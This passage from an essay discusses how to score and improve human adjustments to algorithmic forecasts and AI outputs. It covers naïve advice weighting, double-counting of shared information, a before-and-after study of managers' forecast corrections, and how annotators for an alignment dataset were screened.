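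One objection is that the score can't distinguish insight from luck. A marketing manager may raise a forecast because of a new slogan and get credit when sales rise for some other reason. Doherty believes that collecting more data would not help. More data can show whether the manager's corrections tend to help or harm, but not why, which a trainer needs to know. In Doherty's hypothetical example, a committee's forecast did worse than the alternative in 11 of 13 weeks. If each week were an independent coin toss, a result that bad would happen only about 1% of the time.

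The warning about gaming is harder to answer. A sales department that has to prove its value may start changing forecasts that need no change, and other departments may then do the same. Scoring direction alone would make this worse, because even a token change in the right direction can earn full marks. Crediting people for leaving correct outputs alone would reduce the temptation.

Doherty also points out that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily make a company more money, since the improvement may cost more than it saves. Weighting errors by their cost partly answers this objection, but the company must also count the time people spend on corrections.

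### Helping people make better corrections

A common mistake is to give a model's answer the same weight every time. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) call this naïve advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100, a planner would have said 120, and the planner always goes halfway, to 110. If the extra 20 comes from a promotion the algorithm doesn't know about, the planner should have said 120. If the planner knows nothing the algorithm doesn't, it would probably have been better to stay at 100, so no single weight λ works in both cases.

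In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Naïve weighting increased their error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which information the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, reduced error by 25%. In a third, teaching people to stop averaging their predictions with the algorithm's, and to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked, reduced error by 34%. Reviewers of AI outputs could likewise start by listing the information they have that the model lacked.

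*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to tell people what information an AI has already used. In its mathematical model, people treat AI advice as independent of what they already know, so a doctor who has read a test result may count it twice if the AI's recommendation relies on the same test. When the overlap in information is moderate, weak AI advice makes decisions worse than no advice, while stronger advice can still help.

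Feedback on past corrections also seems to help, although the evidence is weaker. Legerstee and Franses (2011), in *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, followed 21 managers at a drug company, each forecasting for a different country. In September 2007 the managers attended a session at headquarters that covered their habits, their accuracy and how the statistical model worked. The researchers compared 8,411 forecasts from the 13 months up to then with 1,941 from the next three months:

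| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts raised | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| Forecasts left alone | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Average size of adjustment, relative to the model's forecast | 27.5% | 20.2% |
| Adjustments that made the forecast worse | 50.2% | 48.3% |
| Average change in error, in units sold | +10 | −70 |

The managers went from slightly increasing the model's error to reducing it, but the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). Measured as a percentage of sales, it was far from significant (p = 0.289). There was no control group, and the second period covered only October to December, so the season may explain part of the change. The researchers didn't report how often adjustments went in the right direction, so it's unclear whether the managers became better at judging direction or just made smaller mistakes.

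Legerstee and Franses's review of earlier experiments suggests that such a session should include information about the task itself, such as the statistical properties of the data or a model's forecast. This kind of feedback generally helped people most. Telling them only what happened usually helped least, because they struggled to separate their own mistakes from chance.

How people who label AI outputs are screened is better documented than how they are taught. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how the makers of the Community Alignment dataset had every annotator complete ten practice tasks and explain their choices. Work could continue only if at least 85% of the explanations were of medium or high quality. The makers later asked for explanations of 28% of the annotations, gave annotators extra guidance and removed more than 350 who failed several checks.

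These checks can catch people who copy text or choose carelessly, but an annotator can still give a clear explanation for a wrong choice. The checks also can't show whether the guidance worked, because every annotator went through the same process. A trial could test this by randomly assigning annotators to receive feedback on direction, size, both or neither, and then scoring all of them on new reference items.
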